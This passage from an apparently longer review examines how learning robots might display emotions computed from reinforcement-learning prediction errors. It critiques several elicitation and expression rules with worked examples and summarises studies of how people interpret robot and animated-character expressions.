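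Broekens proposes three checks for labeling a signal as an emotion. The label should be consistent with theory, and the signal should reproduce both general patterns such as habituation and measured intensities of human emotion. In 2018 Broekens considered the first two checks done and left the third to future work. In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens also complains that the field has no benchmark scenarios. Researchers reinvent similar tasks under different names without first replicating each other's results, and small differences between tasks can change the outcome a lot.

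A simulated joy signal could rise and fall exactly as human joy does and still not help a teacher decide what to do next. None of the simulation studies had people interpret the emotions. In 2023, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens wrote that evidence supported the plausibility of the simulated emotions, but that experimental evidence of their usefulness to human teachers was lacking.

### Whether emotions really are prediction errors

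A designer could use the definitions above as a convenient code without assuming anything about human psychology. Broekens goes much further, claiming that all emotions, in animals as well as people, are manifestations of prediction errors. He argues that emotions and prediction errors have similar triggers, similar effects on later behaviour, and a similar purpose, which is the long-term well-being of the individual.

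The psychological evidence that Broekens cites is mostly about reference points. Someone who has lost half of a million and someone who has just won a first half million own the same amount but feel very different. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that unexpected outcomes have a stronger emotional effect. Philip Brickman and his colleagues found no measurable difference in the happiness of lottery winners a year later. These findings are good reasons not to equate joy with reward or with value. They are weaker evidence for prediction errors in particular, since any theory in which people compare events with their expectations, including Reisenzein's, would predict much the same. Broekens and Chetouani also point out that dopamine activity in the brain correlates with prediction errors and dopamine with euphoria, but these correlations do not establish that euphoria is a prediction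 error.

Robb Rutledge and his colleagues tested the link more directly in 2014. They had people choose between certain and risky amounts of money and repeatedly asked how happy they were at that moment. Happiness followed a combination of recent expectations and the resulting prediction errors, rather than total earnings, and the pattern held when the experiment was repeated with 18,420 people on smartphones. This is considerably better evidence than an analogy, but it does not quite show that happiness and prediction error are the same thing, because expectations also contributed to happiness and the effect of each outcome lasted over several later choices. A display that shows only the latest δ leaves out both the expectations and the lasting effect of earlier outcomes.

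Part of the claim's strength also comes from Broekens's definition of emotion as a good or bad experience in reaction to an event that gives feedback for changing future action. A prediction error fits this definition almost automatically. Broekens excludes rage, sexual drive and the startle response as "proto-emotions", and excludes surprise because it need not be good or bad. Reisenzein's theory, from which Moerland and colleagues took their formula, counts surprise among its seven emotions. Broekens calls the disagreement a matter of definition and adds that neutral surprise seems to be rare in nature.

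Learning without showing any emotion may not be so rare for a robot. Suppose a robot finds its usual door closed and takes another that is just as good. It loses nothing, so the prediction error δ is 0 and it shows no emotion, even though it has changed its model of the house. An owner who relied on the display would miss this learning.

Broekens also acknowledges that the theory does not clearly explain reactions to music and humour, and that guilt and anger require an agent that can attribute actions to others. Broekens considers human adults unsuitable for studying the basis of emotion because they have strong habits, imagine things during experiments and control what they feel. That may be right, but excluding adults makes the theory harder to test, since they are the easiest subjects to question. A robot with these computations simulates emotions, and Broekens does not claim that it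 feels anything.

The names of these emotions are more provisional than the main claim suggests. Broekens warns that joy, distress, hope and fear refer to particular calculations and "should not be taken literally", and elsewhere lists as an open question whether joy equals the prediction error. Broekens and Chetouani doubt whether joy is the best emotion to express when learning goes well, and they suspect that people would understand continued distress better as frustration. Such a warning is enough in a theoretical paper, but people watching a robot see only its expression, and they will take a smile literally unless somebody tells them not to.

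### Drives, appraisals, values and reflexes

Prediction errors are only one possible source of a robot's emotions. The survey by Moerland and colleagues sorts elicitation rules into four types.

| Type | What the program computes the emotion from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Homeostasis | How far an internal variable, such as energy, is from its target | Low energy produces sadness |
| Appraisal | An evaluation of the event, using the agent's history or its model | An unlikely transition produces surprise |
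| Value and reward | Rewards, value estimates or prediction errors | A positive prediction error produces joy |
| Hard-wired | A property that the robot senses directly | A collision produces frustration |

The TDRL theory belongs to the value and reward type, which also includes competing rules for computing emotions. In the robot Maggie, for instance, the fear attached to a state was the worst estimate the robot had ever associated with it. Maggie therefore remembered bad places but could not foresee a feared event until it was one step away.

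Broekens and Chetouani prefer this type because it is more general than appraisal rules, which use processes outside the basic learning algorithm. Researchers also disagree on the appraisal formulas, which the survey gives as another reason to be wary of them. Control, for example, is appraisal theorists' term for roughly how much influence someone has over a situation. One program computed it from the number of visits to a state, another from the absence of obstacles, and a third from the agent's ratio of successes to failures. The same posture expressing control could therefore indicate quite different things in two robots.

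The boundary between appraisals and values is not very firm, however. One program in the survey computes motivational relevance, another common appraisal, as 1/(1 + distance to the goal), which gives 0.25 at three steps away, but two others compute it from the prediction error. Curiosity also blurs the boundary. The survey classifies it under appraisal, but Broekens and Chetouani's household robot showed joy in the bedroom because it earned reward for reducing its uncertainty. The robot's joy is still a prediction error, but the reward behind it comes from the kind of additional process they wanted to avoid.

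*Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen, 2023) joins the two types by expressing three appraisals in terms of prediction-error updates. The appraisals are whether an event matters to a goal, whether it helps or hinders that goal, and how much power the person has to deal with it. They come from the component process model, psychologist Klaus Scherer's theory that a person evaluates an event in a series of checks. The formulas do not depend on a particular task, so they keep the generality that Broekens and Chetouani wanted.

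The check for power could help a display separate anger or frustration from sadness, which a negative prediction error alone cannot do. Appraisal theories associate anger with at least some feeling of power. A robot that computed both prediction error and power could look frustrated when it still had a way to improve matters and sad when it had none, and a teacher might respond quite differently to each.

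## Displays of certainty and of the amount learned

Joy and distress show whether the last step turned out better or worse than expected. A teacher may also want to know whether an estimate has settled, so that more feedback would change it little, or whether a robot that keeps failing is learning anything. Researchers have built displays for both purposes from the same value estimates and prediction errors. The display of certainty uses hope and fear in a sense that contradicts the TDRL theory, and the display of the amount learned ignores whether an outcome was good or bad.

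### Hope as a settled estimate

In *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*, Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues (2022) had 28 people teach a humanoid robot a small version of the board game Mastermind. Each person chose a secret code of two balls in up to three colours. The robot guessed by pointing at one ball after another, and the person rated each attempt with a whole number from −3 to 3. With half of the participants, the robot also showed hope or fear while it pointed. Angelopoulos and colleagues say they use these emotions to show how certain the robot is about the action, unlike Broekens and Chetouani, who use them for prediction errors that the robot anticipates.

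Their elicitation rule first compares the estimate for an action before and after an update:

relative change in Q = |(new Q − old Q) / old Q|

The robot shows hope if the change is 10% or less, and fear if it is more. The intensity depends on the proportional change in prediction error since the previous update.

| Relative change in δ | Q changed by 10% or less | Q changed by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|
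| Below 0.25 | Strong hope | Weak fear |
| From 0.25 to below 0.50 | Hope | Fear |
| 0.50 or more | Weak hope | Strong fear |

Suppose a pleasant surprise raises an estimate from 0.50 to 0.80. Under the TDRL theory the robot shows joy, because an estimate rises only when δ is positive. Under the certainty rule it shows fear, because the estimate has changed by 0.30/0.50 = 60%. If a small disappointment instead lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.48, the robot shows distress under the TDRL theory but hope under the certainty rule, because the estimate has changed by only 4%.

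The two rules also produce hope under different conditions. The taxi agent that Moerland and colleagues simulated had no hope while it was certain of a successful drop-off. The certainty rule would make an agent in that position settle on hope, so someone who had learned to read one agent's displays would misread the other's.

A teacher could use the display of hope to tell whether recent feedback has still been changing the robot's estimate, which is not very clear from the robot's behaviour or its joy. Hope here does not mean that the robot expects anything good. A robot with a stable estimate of −0.8 for some move would look hopeful whenever it made that move. The robot from the earlier example that keeps to a detour because it undervalues a shortcut would look hopeful too, since its estimate for the detour has settled.

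The same robot also shows joy and sadness, but only in response to the person's rating. A positive rating produces joy and a negative one sadness, and the relative change from the previous rating sets the intensity. If a teacher gives 3 twice in a row, the second rating produces weak joy, while a drop from 3 to 1, a change of 67%, produces strong joy. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that these reactions carry no information about the learning, but a teacher who sees all four emotions has to know to ignore joy and sadness when judging what the robot has learned.

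### What a percentage hides

The ratio is undefined when the old estimate is 0, which is the case at the first update for the many agents that start with every estimate at 0. A programmer can add an exception for that case, but small estimates remain a problem. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 is a change of 100% and produces fear, while a rise from 1.00 to 1.09 is nine times as large but a change of only 9%, and produces hope. In the Mastermind game, ratings run from −3 to 3, so an estimate can also pass close to zero in the middle of training and produce fear for that reason alone.

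The rule also depends on the learning rate, because each update changes the estimate by αδ. With α = 0.1, the change stays within 10% whenever the error is no larger than the estimate, which is a very generous standard of certainty. Suppose an estimate starts at 0 and moves towards a steady target of 1. With α = 0.1, the robot first shows hope at the eighth update, when its estimate is 0.52, so it looks certain with almost half the distance still to go. With α = 0.5, it first shows hope at the fourth update, when its estimate is 0.875.

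The intensity of the displayed hope hardly reflects progress in this example. Each error is smaller than the last by the fraction α, so the relative change in δ always equals α. The robot with α = 0.1 shows strong hope from the start, and the robot with α = 0.5 shows weak hope however long it trains. Angelopoulos and colleagues expect the robot's emotions to converge to strong hope as it learns, but with a steady target this happens only if α is below 0.25. People's ratings vary, so a real display would be less regular.

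In a later study, *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues returned to basing facial expressions on the sign and size of the prediction error. They used the "confidence" face for errors between zero and one billionth.

### Insight, a signal without a sign

Hilpert and colleagues proposed Insight as a signal of how much a robot has just learned. It is the average size of the last N prediction errors, ignoring their sign:

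Insight(t) = (|δ(t−1)| + |δ(t−2)| + … + |δ(t−N)|) / N

Hilpert and colleagues ignore the sign of the error because the robot can learn as much from a disappointment as from a pleasant surprise. Suppose the cleaning robot takes five steps. In one it cleans a dirt patch, with an error of 0.67, in another it breaks a vase, with an error of −0.83, and in the other three there is no error. Insight is then (0.67 + 0.83)/5 = 0.30. If the signs counted, the average would be −0.03, and the display would show almost nothing despite two informative steps. They average over several steps because an observer could easily miss a signal that lasted for only one.

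Insight has no positive or negative sign, so it is doubtful whether it is an emotion. Broekens, who co-wrote the paper, requires every emotion to be positive or negative. He excludes surprise, confusion and flow partly because they concern the general state of someone's information processing, and the same is true of Insight. Hilpert and colleagues call it an "affective signal" and do not claim that a prediction error is equivalent to human insight.

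They designed Insight against one particular misconception, which they call "absence of learning". It is the belief that a robot that fails or explores is broken, too weak for the task or not learning at all, and they found it in answers that Hilpert and colleagues had earlier collected from 34 onlookers. A teacher who believes this may tell the robot to try something else just when it is learning from what it does. The design follows five criteria:

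1. Relevance: the signal addresses a misunderstanding that researchers have actually observed.
2. Interpretability: it corresponds to a concept that people grasp intuitively.
3. Faithfulness: it reflects a relevant part of the learning process.
4. Scalability: it works for short and long tasks.
5. Generalizability: it uses only standard parts of reinforcement learning, so that other agents can have it too.

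Insight does best on the fifth criterion, since any agent that computes prediction errors can produce it. It would not suit every learner, because some methods, as Broekens and Chetouani point out, adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of learning values. Scalability depends on N, which a designer has to choose again for each task. Hilpert and colleagues set it to 5 by hand for their grid and recommend studies with people to find the right length elsewhere.

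Interpretability is the most debatable property of Insight, which is meant to represent the "aha" moment when someone who has been stuck suddenly recognises a solution. A Q-learning agent with α = 0.1 never changes a single estimate that suddenly, because each update closes only a tenth of the gap between the estimate and its target. Insight also rises when the robot breaks a vase, which few people would interpret as discovering a solution.

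### What the simulation showed

Hilpert and colleagues tracked Insight, the cleaning robot's average error, over 300 training episodes. They asked whether the signal rose at the right moments and places, followed the course of training, and differed between kinds of event.

They found early peaks, a later drift of the largest error from the exit towards the start, and a spike after every reward or penalty early in training. The average signal was scattered across the grid in the first third of training, concentrated around the obstacles in the second, and almost gone except at the vases in the last. The signal faded faster with a higher learning rate.

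Most of this follows from the update rule. Broekens and Chetouani had already plotted the same fading for a Q-learning agent in a ten-by-ten maze and noted that it generally occurs when learning a fixed task. The simulation confirms that Insight follows the prediction errors, but this was almost inevitable because Insight is calculated from them.

The signal was above zero even on bare floor, which Hilpert and colleagues take as evidence that the robot was learning from steps without reward. The corridor example showed that it was, but the signal is an average over five steps, so a broken vase also raises it on the next few floor cells, whether or not the robot learns anything there. The averages for each kind of cell cannot separate these two causes.

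A more demanding test would include a robot that is not learning. Suppose a fault sets the learning rate to 0, so that the cleaning robot computes its errors but never changes its table, in which every estimate is 0. Each dirt patch then gives an error of 0.5, and each vase or exit an error of size 1, every day, so insight never fades. A teacher would see a robot that keeps failing while showing a strong signal of learning, and would be wrong to wait for it to improve.

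Multiplying the size of the error, |δ|, by the learning rate, α, would fix this case, because the product is the change in a single estimate, which is 0 for the faulty robot. Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, distinguish how badly an outcome violated expectations from how much the predictions have improved and how much the estimates have changed. The size of δ measures the violation, so by this classification Insight measures surprise and not the amount learned. The two are proportional as long as the learning rate stays the same.

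Hilpert and colleagues also suggest that once the signal fades, there is little point in further teaching a robot that behaves well, while one that behaves badly needs instruction. If the robot kept to its detour, a teacher following this rule would see the longer route and no signal, and would step in. The rule would fail at the start of training if the robot had not yet received any reward or penalty. As with joy, the display would then stay blank, and the exploring robot would look exactly like one that does not learn, which is the misconception that Insight is supposed to correct. The grid avoids this problem because it has several vases for the robot to run into. No human participant has yet seen the signal, so whether teachers would follow the rule is unknown.

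### Why broken vases give the largest signal

Breaking a vase produced by far the highest average Insight. Hilpert and colleagues call this pattern "trauma-like". They say the word should not be taken literally, but also suggest that the robot remembers these events as more traumatic than positive ones.

A short calculation suggests the opposite. Suppose the robot hits the same vase with the same move several times. Its estimate of the move's value starts at 0, the penalty for each hit is 1, and the calculation ignores the value of what follows. Each hit moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining distance to −1, so after n hits the estimate is −(1 − 0.9ⁿ) and the size of the next error is 0.9ⁿ.

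| Earlier hits | Estimate before the next hit | Size of the next error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | −0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10 | −0.65 | 0.35 |
| 22 | −0.90 | 0.10 |

The signal is largest when the robot has stored least about the vase. A robot with a strong memory of the vase would have an estimate close to −1 and would produce almost no signal at the next hit. The signal stays high in practice because an estimate of −0.10 is enough to make the robot prefer another move, so it rarely hits the vase again or updates the estimate. Hilpert and colleagues give the same reason why the signal does not decay, but the word "trauma" wrongly suggests that the robot has a strong memory of the vase.

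The reward for reaching the exit is as large as the penalty for moving into a vase, so under the same simplified assumptions the first error is 1 in both cases. The errors average 0.82 if the robot makes one particular move into a vase five times, and 0.04 if it makes one particular move into the exit 250 times. This difference comes entirely from the number of visits, not from a greater sensitivity to bad outcomes.

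The effect is stronger because the robot's table holds a separate estimate for each direction from which the robot can enter a cell and for each combination of cleaned patches. With four directions and four combinations, a vase in the open has 16 estimates. A robot that has broken a vase many times from the left will still produce an error of about 1 when it first comes from above, so its owner would see it display shock at a familiar outcome.

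Hilpert and colleagues imagine using the signal to explain why a robot avoids an empty corner, by tracing the habit to an obstacle that somebody has since removed. That would require a record of past signals, because a robot that stays out of the corner produces no error there. If it did enter after five earlier hits, it would expect −0.41 but receive no penalty, so the error would be +0.41. This counts as joy in the TDRL theory, but Insight cannot distinguish it from another bad experience.

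### A reward that depends on a coin

In the cleaning robot's grid, the same move always has the same result. Suppose instead that a move ends the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0, depending on a fair coin toss. The best possible estimate of the reward is 0.5. Once the robot has reached that estimate, every toss gives an error of +0.5 or −0.5, and Insight over a run of tosses stays at 0.5 although the robot has nothing left to learn.

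The signal is no higher at the beginning. With an estimate of 0, half of the tosses give an error of 1 and half give none, so the average size is again 0.5. The same is true for any estimate q between 0 and 1, because half of the errors have size 1 − q and half have size q. Insight would on average be the same at the first toss and after a thousand, so a teacher could not use its fading as a cue to step in.

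The certainty rule also does badly here. With α = 0.1, each losing toss lowers the estimate by exactly 10%, which counts as hope. A winning toss counts as fear whenever the estimate is below 0.5. At an estimate of 0.45, for example, the robot displays hope after a loss and fear after a win.

This weakness of the prediction error is well known in machine learning, where programs use its size to decide what to learn from. One standard technique stores past steps and replays those with the largest errors more often. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, tested it on a choice between five options that each gave an average reward of 2. The rewards varied little for the first option and widely for the last. The technique replayed the noisiest options too often and learned the averages less accurately than a method that took the noise into account.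 In a grid with some cells that gave random rewards, it also concentrated on those cells, though it learned faster than a method that replayed all stored steps equally often. A teacher guided by Insight might well give most attention to the parts of a task that are merely unpredictable.

### Separating noise from learning

Designers of curious agents have long faced this difficulty, which they call the "noisy TV" problem. An agent rewarded for prediction errors will stay in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next picture. Several of the designers' solutions could be adapted for a display.

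One approach is to measure improvement instead of error. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward an agent when its model predicts better than the previous version did. For the coin, the average error is 0.5 before and after an update, so the measure is zero on average. But comparing the two versions on the toss that prompted the update would make every toss look like progress. If the robot wins a toss with an estimate of 0.50, for example, the estimate rises to 0.55 and the error on that toss falls from 0.50 to 0.45. Hou and colleagues avoid this problem with a second network that learns to predict the previous version's average error.

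Another solution is to subtract the part of the error that learning cannot remove. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, train a second network to estimate this part for each step. They expected this network to learn faster than the main model because it only has to learn how hard a step is to predict, not what will happen. It did so in their experiments on a grid with unpredictable cells. For the coin, the signal would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. For the vase, nothing would be subtracted because the penalty is always the same, so the signal would remain 0.9ⁿ. This works if the display is meant to show how much the robot still has to learn about a step, but the signal no longer shows what the robot has just learned.

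Both groups tested their measures as rewards for exploring agents, not as signals to people, and measured errors in predicting the agent's next observation. Errors in value estimates are harder to handle because the target changes whenever the estimates for later steps change. The part of the error to subtract would therefore be hard to determine until most of the learning was over.

The learner can also adjust its own learning rate. Linke and colleagues observe that a learner with a fixed rate will "forever chase the noise". They gave their learners a method that lowers the rate when errors keep changing sign and keeps it high when most errors have the same sign. For coin flips, the rate falls towards zero, and so does the change in the estimate. They compared 14 measures for guiding what an agent should practise next, on problems that mixed noisy, drifting and constant quantities. Once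 the learners could adjust their rates, the change in the estimates was among the most reliable measures. The size of the error, on which Insight is based, performed poorly.

All of these repairs add to the basic algorithm, but Hilpert and colleagues deliberately kept Insight simple so that it would follow the learning closely. For a robot with a small table, the addition could be modest. A designer could keep a running average of the signed errors for each of the 1,024 estimates and display the average's size. Wins and losses at the coin would largely cancel out, while repeated hits on a vase would not. But the average would react too slowly to show much of an "aha" moment. If the newest error counts for a tenth, the first broken vase would move the display by only 0.1.

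## From a computed emotion to a face, a gesture or a voice

The expression rule turns a computed emotion into something people can see or hear. For example, it might turn a joy of 0.67 into a smile that raises the corners of the mouth by 67% of their range for two seconds. This step can lose or distort information even when the elicitation rule is perfect. If every joy above 0.1 produces the same smile, people cannot tell a joy of 0.2 from a joy of 0.9. If the motors need a second to form the smile and the robot breaks a vase in the meantime, the smile will look like a reaction to the broken vase.

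### Which face, how strong and for how long

Broekens and Chetouani propose showing joy as joy, distress as sadness, fear as fear and hope as positive surprise. Hope and fear both have wide eyes and an open mouth but differ in the curve of the mouth. People quite often confuse surprise with fear on robot and human faces, but Broekens and Chetouani expect no such confusion here, because the TDRL theory does not count neutral surprise as an emotion. Even if the robot never shows neutral surprise, someone who sees its wide eyes may still think that something has just startled it, when it is in fact predicting something.

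Frustration, which Broekens and Chetouani consider as a label for continued distress, would need a rule that takes earlier errors into account. If the cleaning robot looked sad after one negative error and frustrated after three in a row, it would hardly ever look frustrated, because it crosses bare floor between vases and the small errors there interrupt the run. A designer could instead count the negative errors in the last twenty steps, but the theory doesn't specify how many steps to include or how many errors should trigger the change.

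It is also unclear whether a robot should show an emotion at its computed intensity. In unpublished work, Broekens normalised the prediction error before showing it as a more or less pleased expression on a simple iconic face, so that the size of the rewards did not affect the expression. Normalising makes sense because if a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the errors become ten times as large but the best behaviour stays the same.

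The choice of divisor matters, though. In the two-step corridor, joy at the last step was 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over four runs. Dividing by the largest error so far preserves this series, whatever the scale of the rewards. Dividing by the error on the previous run gives 0.5 every time, so the smile never fades and the owner cannot see that the robot has got used to the reward. Dividing by the largest error so far is also risky, because after one accident with an error of −100, a joy of 0.5 would become 0.005, too faint to see on the robot's face.

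Timing raises a similar problem. Human expressions begin slightly after the event, build up, hold and fade, and Broekens and Chetouani regard it as an open question how to produce this timing from prediction errors. One simple rule keeps half of the displayed emotion at each step and adds the new error. Suppose the cleaning robot cleans a patch (0.67), takes two steps without error, breaks a vase (−0.83) and takes one more step without error. The displayed values are then 0.67, 0.34, 0.17, −0.75 and −0.37. Without the carry-over, each emotion would show for only one step, and an onlooker could miss it. But the carry-over also makes the robot look distressed on a floor cell where nothing went wrong, so a teacher who looks up at that moment may correct the wrong move.

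People may also expect a robot to act on the emotion it shows. Broekens and Chetouani point out that someone who sees a robot express fear will probably assume that it is going to do something about the danger. In some designs, however, the emotion does not affect the robot's choices. An owner who sees such a robot look frightened at the top of the stairs may trust it to stop, but the fear will not make it do so.

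### A complete rule for one robot

*Unveiling the Learning Curve*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, gives a complete rule for turning prediction error into expressions. In the study, 108 people watched a Furhat robot, a head with a projected face, learn to move two cubes between three pillars to match an arrangement that the participant had chosen. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the arrangement, −0.001 for each step and −1 for running out of steps. One version of the robot commented on its moves and another made faces. Each range of the prediction error had its own faces and sentences, and the table gives one example for each range.

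| Prediction error δ | Sentence | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | "WOW, exploring is good for me" | Elation |
| Above 0.1, up to 1 | "I am doing great" | Strong happiness or surprise |
| Above 0.00001, up to 0.1 | "I am learning" | Medium happiness or surprise |
| Above 0.000000001, up to 0.00001 | "I am getting better" | Weak happiness or surprise |
| From 0 to 0.000000001 | "I am learning in baby steps" | Confidence |
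| Below 0, down to −0.0009 | "I could have made a better choice" | Weak disgust or sadness |
| Below −0.0009, down to −0.001 | "This is not good" | Medium disgust or sadness |
| Below −0.001, down to −1 | "It was not a good move at all" | Strong disgust or sadness |
| Below −1 | "From all these mistakes, I should have learned something" | Anger |

Where the table lists two faces, the robot can alternate between them for variety. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe disgust as aversion to the robot's own performance and sadness as a sense of regret, but the same error produces both, and the rule doesn't determine whether the robot has a reason for aversion or for regret. A viewer therefore learns nothing from whether the robot looks disgusted or sad.

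The intensities are also uneven. Angelopoulos and colleagues link intensity to the logarithm of the error, citing research on how people perceive their own emotions. The medium range fits this for positive errors, where it spans a factor of 10,000, but for negative errors it spans a factor of only 1.1. An error of 0.05 therefore produces medium happiness, while an error of −0.05 produces the strongest sadness. An error of 0.0005 still produces medium happiness, but an error of −0.0005 produces only weak sadness.

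The negative cut-offs are very close to the step cost, so tiny differences between routine moves change the robot's facial expression. Angelopoulos and colleagues compute the error from the values of states, as r + γV(s′) − V(s). If all values start at 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, a state's value falls to about −0.0001 when the robot first leaves it.

| Routine move, at a cost of 0.001 | δ | Face |
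|---|---|---|
| From a new state to another new state | −0.001 | Medium disgust or sadness |
| From a state it has left once before to a new state | −0.0009 | Weak disgust or sadness |
| From a new state to a state it has left once before | −0.0011 | Strong disgust or sadness |

None of these moves is worse than the others in a way that would matter to a viewer. The strong face also appears for every error down to −1, which is about 900 times as large as the error in the last row.

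The rule would work less well on another task. An untrained cleaning robot has errors of 0 on bare floor, so it would look confident, or announce that it was learning in baby steps, while learning nothing. With a penalty of 0.01 for each step, an untrained robot would show its strongest disgust or sadness at nearly every ordinary move. The rule also has no negative counterpart to the confident face, so a robot whose estimates approach their final values from above would keep looking slightly disgusted or sad, however small its errors became.

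A third version of the Furhat used faces for small positive errors and speech for most larger ones. It said "I am learning in baby steps" for errors of up to 0.1, a hundred million times the limit in the speaking version. Broekens and Chetouani want robots to express emotions consistently for transparency, but these two versions of the same robot use the same sentence for very different ranges of error. A designer could fix much of the table by setting the cut-offs as fractions of the task's largest reward and keeping the face neutral for the penalty for an ordinary step.

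### Whether people can name the emotion

Many robots have no face to animate. In *On The Emotional Transparency of a Non Humanoid Social Robot*, Vigni, Rossi and colleagues had 102 people rate a robot's colours, movements and sounds. They note that it is difficult to identify which cues matter most and how many a robot needs. Fiorini et al. (2024) suggest that combining speech with matching visible cues may make emotions easier to recognise and seem stronger. A robot could also use speech to say things that a face cannot show, such as "I expected dirt here". The Furhat mostly used its sentences to grade the last move, which a face could also have done.

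In *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026) tested how well people could recognise emotions portrayed by Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot with a movable head, a rotating base and two antennae, but no facial expressions. They showed 100 people ten clips with sound, each about ten seconds long. After each clip, participants used a wheel based on 20 families of emotion to pick the emotion they thought the robot was trying to portray.

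They picked the intended emotion 30.5% of the time, compared with 5% for random picks from the 20 emotions. They correctly chose a positive or negative emotion in 65.9% of answers, and an intense or calm one in 67.8%. Guessing would get each of these right about half the time. Accuracy varied widely among the emotions that matter most for displays of learning.

| Emotion the robot performed | Chose the exact emotion | Chose a positive or negative emotion correctly |
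|---|---|---|
| Anger | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| Sadness | 55.0% | 98.0% |
| Fear | 39.8% | 49.5% |
| Joy | 17.2% | 79.8% |
| Disgust | 0.0% | 67.3% |

Rogel and colleagues conclude that people recover the broad meaning of an expression better than its exact label. This is encouraging for joy and sadness, because people need only the broad meaning to read the sign of δ. But half of the answers for fear named a positive emotion, and only 36 of the 100 participants placed the same clip on the negative side of a scale from negative to positive. Hope and fear differ in whether the expected outcome is good or bad, so a robot with these gestures could not reliably show people which it was anticipating. Each emotion had only one clip, so other gestures might work better on the same robot.

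Ten seconds is also a long time for a learning robot, because if it takes one step a second, it will be ten steps further on before the gesture ends. The gestures also affected how people judged the robot. On a seven-point scale of warmth, it scored 5.20 when it performed amusement and 2.29 when it performed anger. People also rated it as more trustworthy the more positive they found its expression. A robot that truthfully showed its distress would probably seem less likeable, whether or not people understood the cause.

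### What people infer from the emotion

Suppose that everyone can see the robot is sad. They still have to work out what went wrong. According to appraisal theories, an emotion results from how someone judges an event in the light of their goals and beliefs. De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, propose that observers run this process backwards, which they call reverse appraisal. From the event and the emotion, the observer infers how the other judged the event, and from that what the other wants or intends. The review *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* puts the inference into a formula:

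P(b,d | e,o) ∝ P(e | b,d,o) × P(b,d)

Here b stands for the other's beliefs, d for their desires, e for the emotion and o for the outcome. The observer considers how likely the emotion would be in someone with given beliefs and desires after this outcome, and weights that by how plausible those beliefs and desires were beforehand. The formula requires the observer to know the outcome.

De Melo and colleagues found that people's willingness to cooperate with an animated character depended on which events it smiled at and which it regretted. They had 40 people play 25 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The character was the opponent and always used the same strategy. When it smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the player, people cooperated in 44.6% of rounds. When it showed regret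 after mutual cooperation and smiled after exploiting the player, they cooperated in 23.8%.

In another of their experiments, 926 people imagined playing one round and estimated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the character was to cooperate next. After mutual cooperation, the average was 3.70 if the character did not react, 4.93 if it smiled and 4.68 if it wrote "I like this outcome" instead. People apparently interpreted the smile in roughly the same way as the sentence.

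Another 1,256 people judged how the character saw the outcome. They took sadness to mean that it disliked the outcome, regret to mean that it also blamed itself, and anger to mean that it blamed the player. The Furhat shows anger when δ falls below −1, and a teacher may take this as an accusation, even though a prediction error contains no information about blame. A frustrated face may be misread in the same way. However, the participants faced an opponent, so they had more reason to look for blame than a teacher would.

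The strongest support for displays of prediction error comes from *Affective cognition* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2015), a study of ordinary people's theories of emotion. In it, 100 people saw cartoon figures who each spun a wheel with three possible prizes, and rated how the figures felt. Three of seven features of the result predicted most of the ratings: the amount won, the prediction error (the amount won minus the wheel's average) and the size of that error regardless of sign. The prediction error had a correlation of 0.74 with how positive people thought the figures' emotions were. People therefore already connect pleasure with doing better than expected.

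But the amount won also counted. By this lay theory, a robot that collects a large reward should look pleased even if it expected the reward, whereas TDRL joy is then zero. An owner who sees a blank face after a perfect round of cleaning might think the robot was disappointed.

Ong and colleagues also tested the inference from emotion back to event. They covered the wheel's result, showed 122 people how the figure felt and asked how likely each of the three prizes was. The answers correlated at 0.81 with the predictions of Bayes' rule, so people can infer events from emotions quite well. But the participants had a lot of help, because they could see all three possible results and their odds, and they read the emotions off eight labelled scales instead of a face.

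Someone watching a robot has no such list. Suppose the cleaning robot looks sad behind the sofa, and its owner thinks there is a 60% chance that it hit something, a 30% chance that it found no dirt where it expected some, and a 10% chance that it reached a place it rates lower than it had expected. If each of these would make it look sad with a probability of 0.9, Bayes' rule multiplies all three by the same number, and the odds remain 60 to 30 to 10. The owner can rule out good news from the sad face, but is no closer to knowing which of the three things happened. Most research on such inferences does not cover this situation because, as *Deriving meaning from others’ emotions* points out, most studies give people a clear cause for the emotion.

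Often the owner sees part of what happened and can combine it with the face. Ong and colleagues had 465 people judge emotions from the prize, the face or both. A model that combined the two cues predicted the judgments better than either cue alone. People's judgments followed the face much more closely than the prize when a smile accompanied the smallest prize, but not when a negative face accompanied the largest, apparently because negative faces were less clear cues. A teacher may therefore discount a robot's distress after a move that looks successful, even though the display conveys something the behaviour does not. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* (2024) also found that how far people combine face and context depends on the emotion and on the person.

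A single expression also leaves out the expectation and the result behind a prediction error. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018) found that people could infer what someone wanted from their emotional reactions in every condition. When that person had watched an outcome without causing it, inferring what they had believed depended on whether participants saw their reaction to the expected outcome as well as the actual one. A robot could show both reactions, such as hope before a move and distress after it. An owner who saw hope as the robot approached a corner and distress once it got there could guess that it had expected dirt. A robot without a model cannot compute hope, but it could show its estimate for the next move instead.

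Designers could also start from the way people interpret a robot's expressions, as *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) argues they should. For a learning robot, that would mean showing people several candidate displays, asking them what had just happened to the robot, and keeping the displays that let most people tell a missing patch of dirt from a broken vase.

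## Whether people understand the learner better

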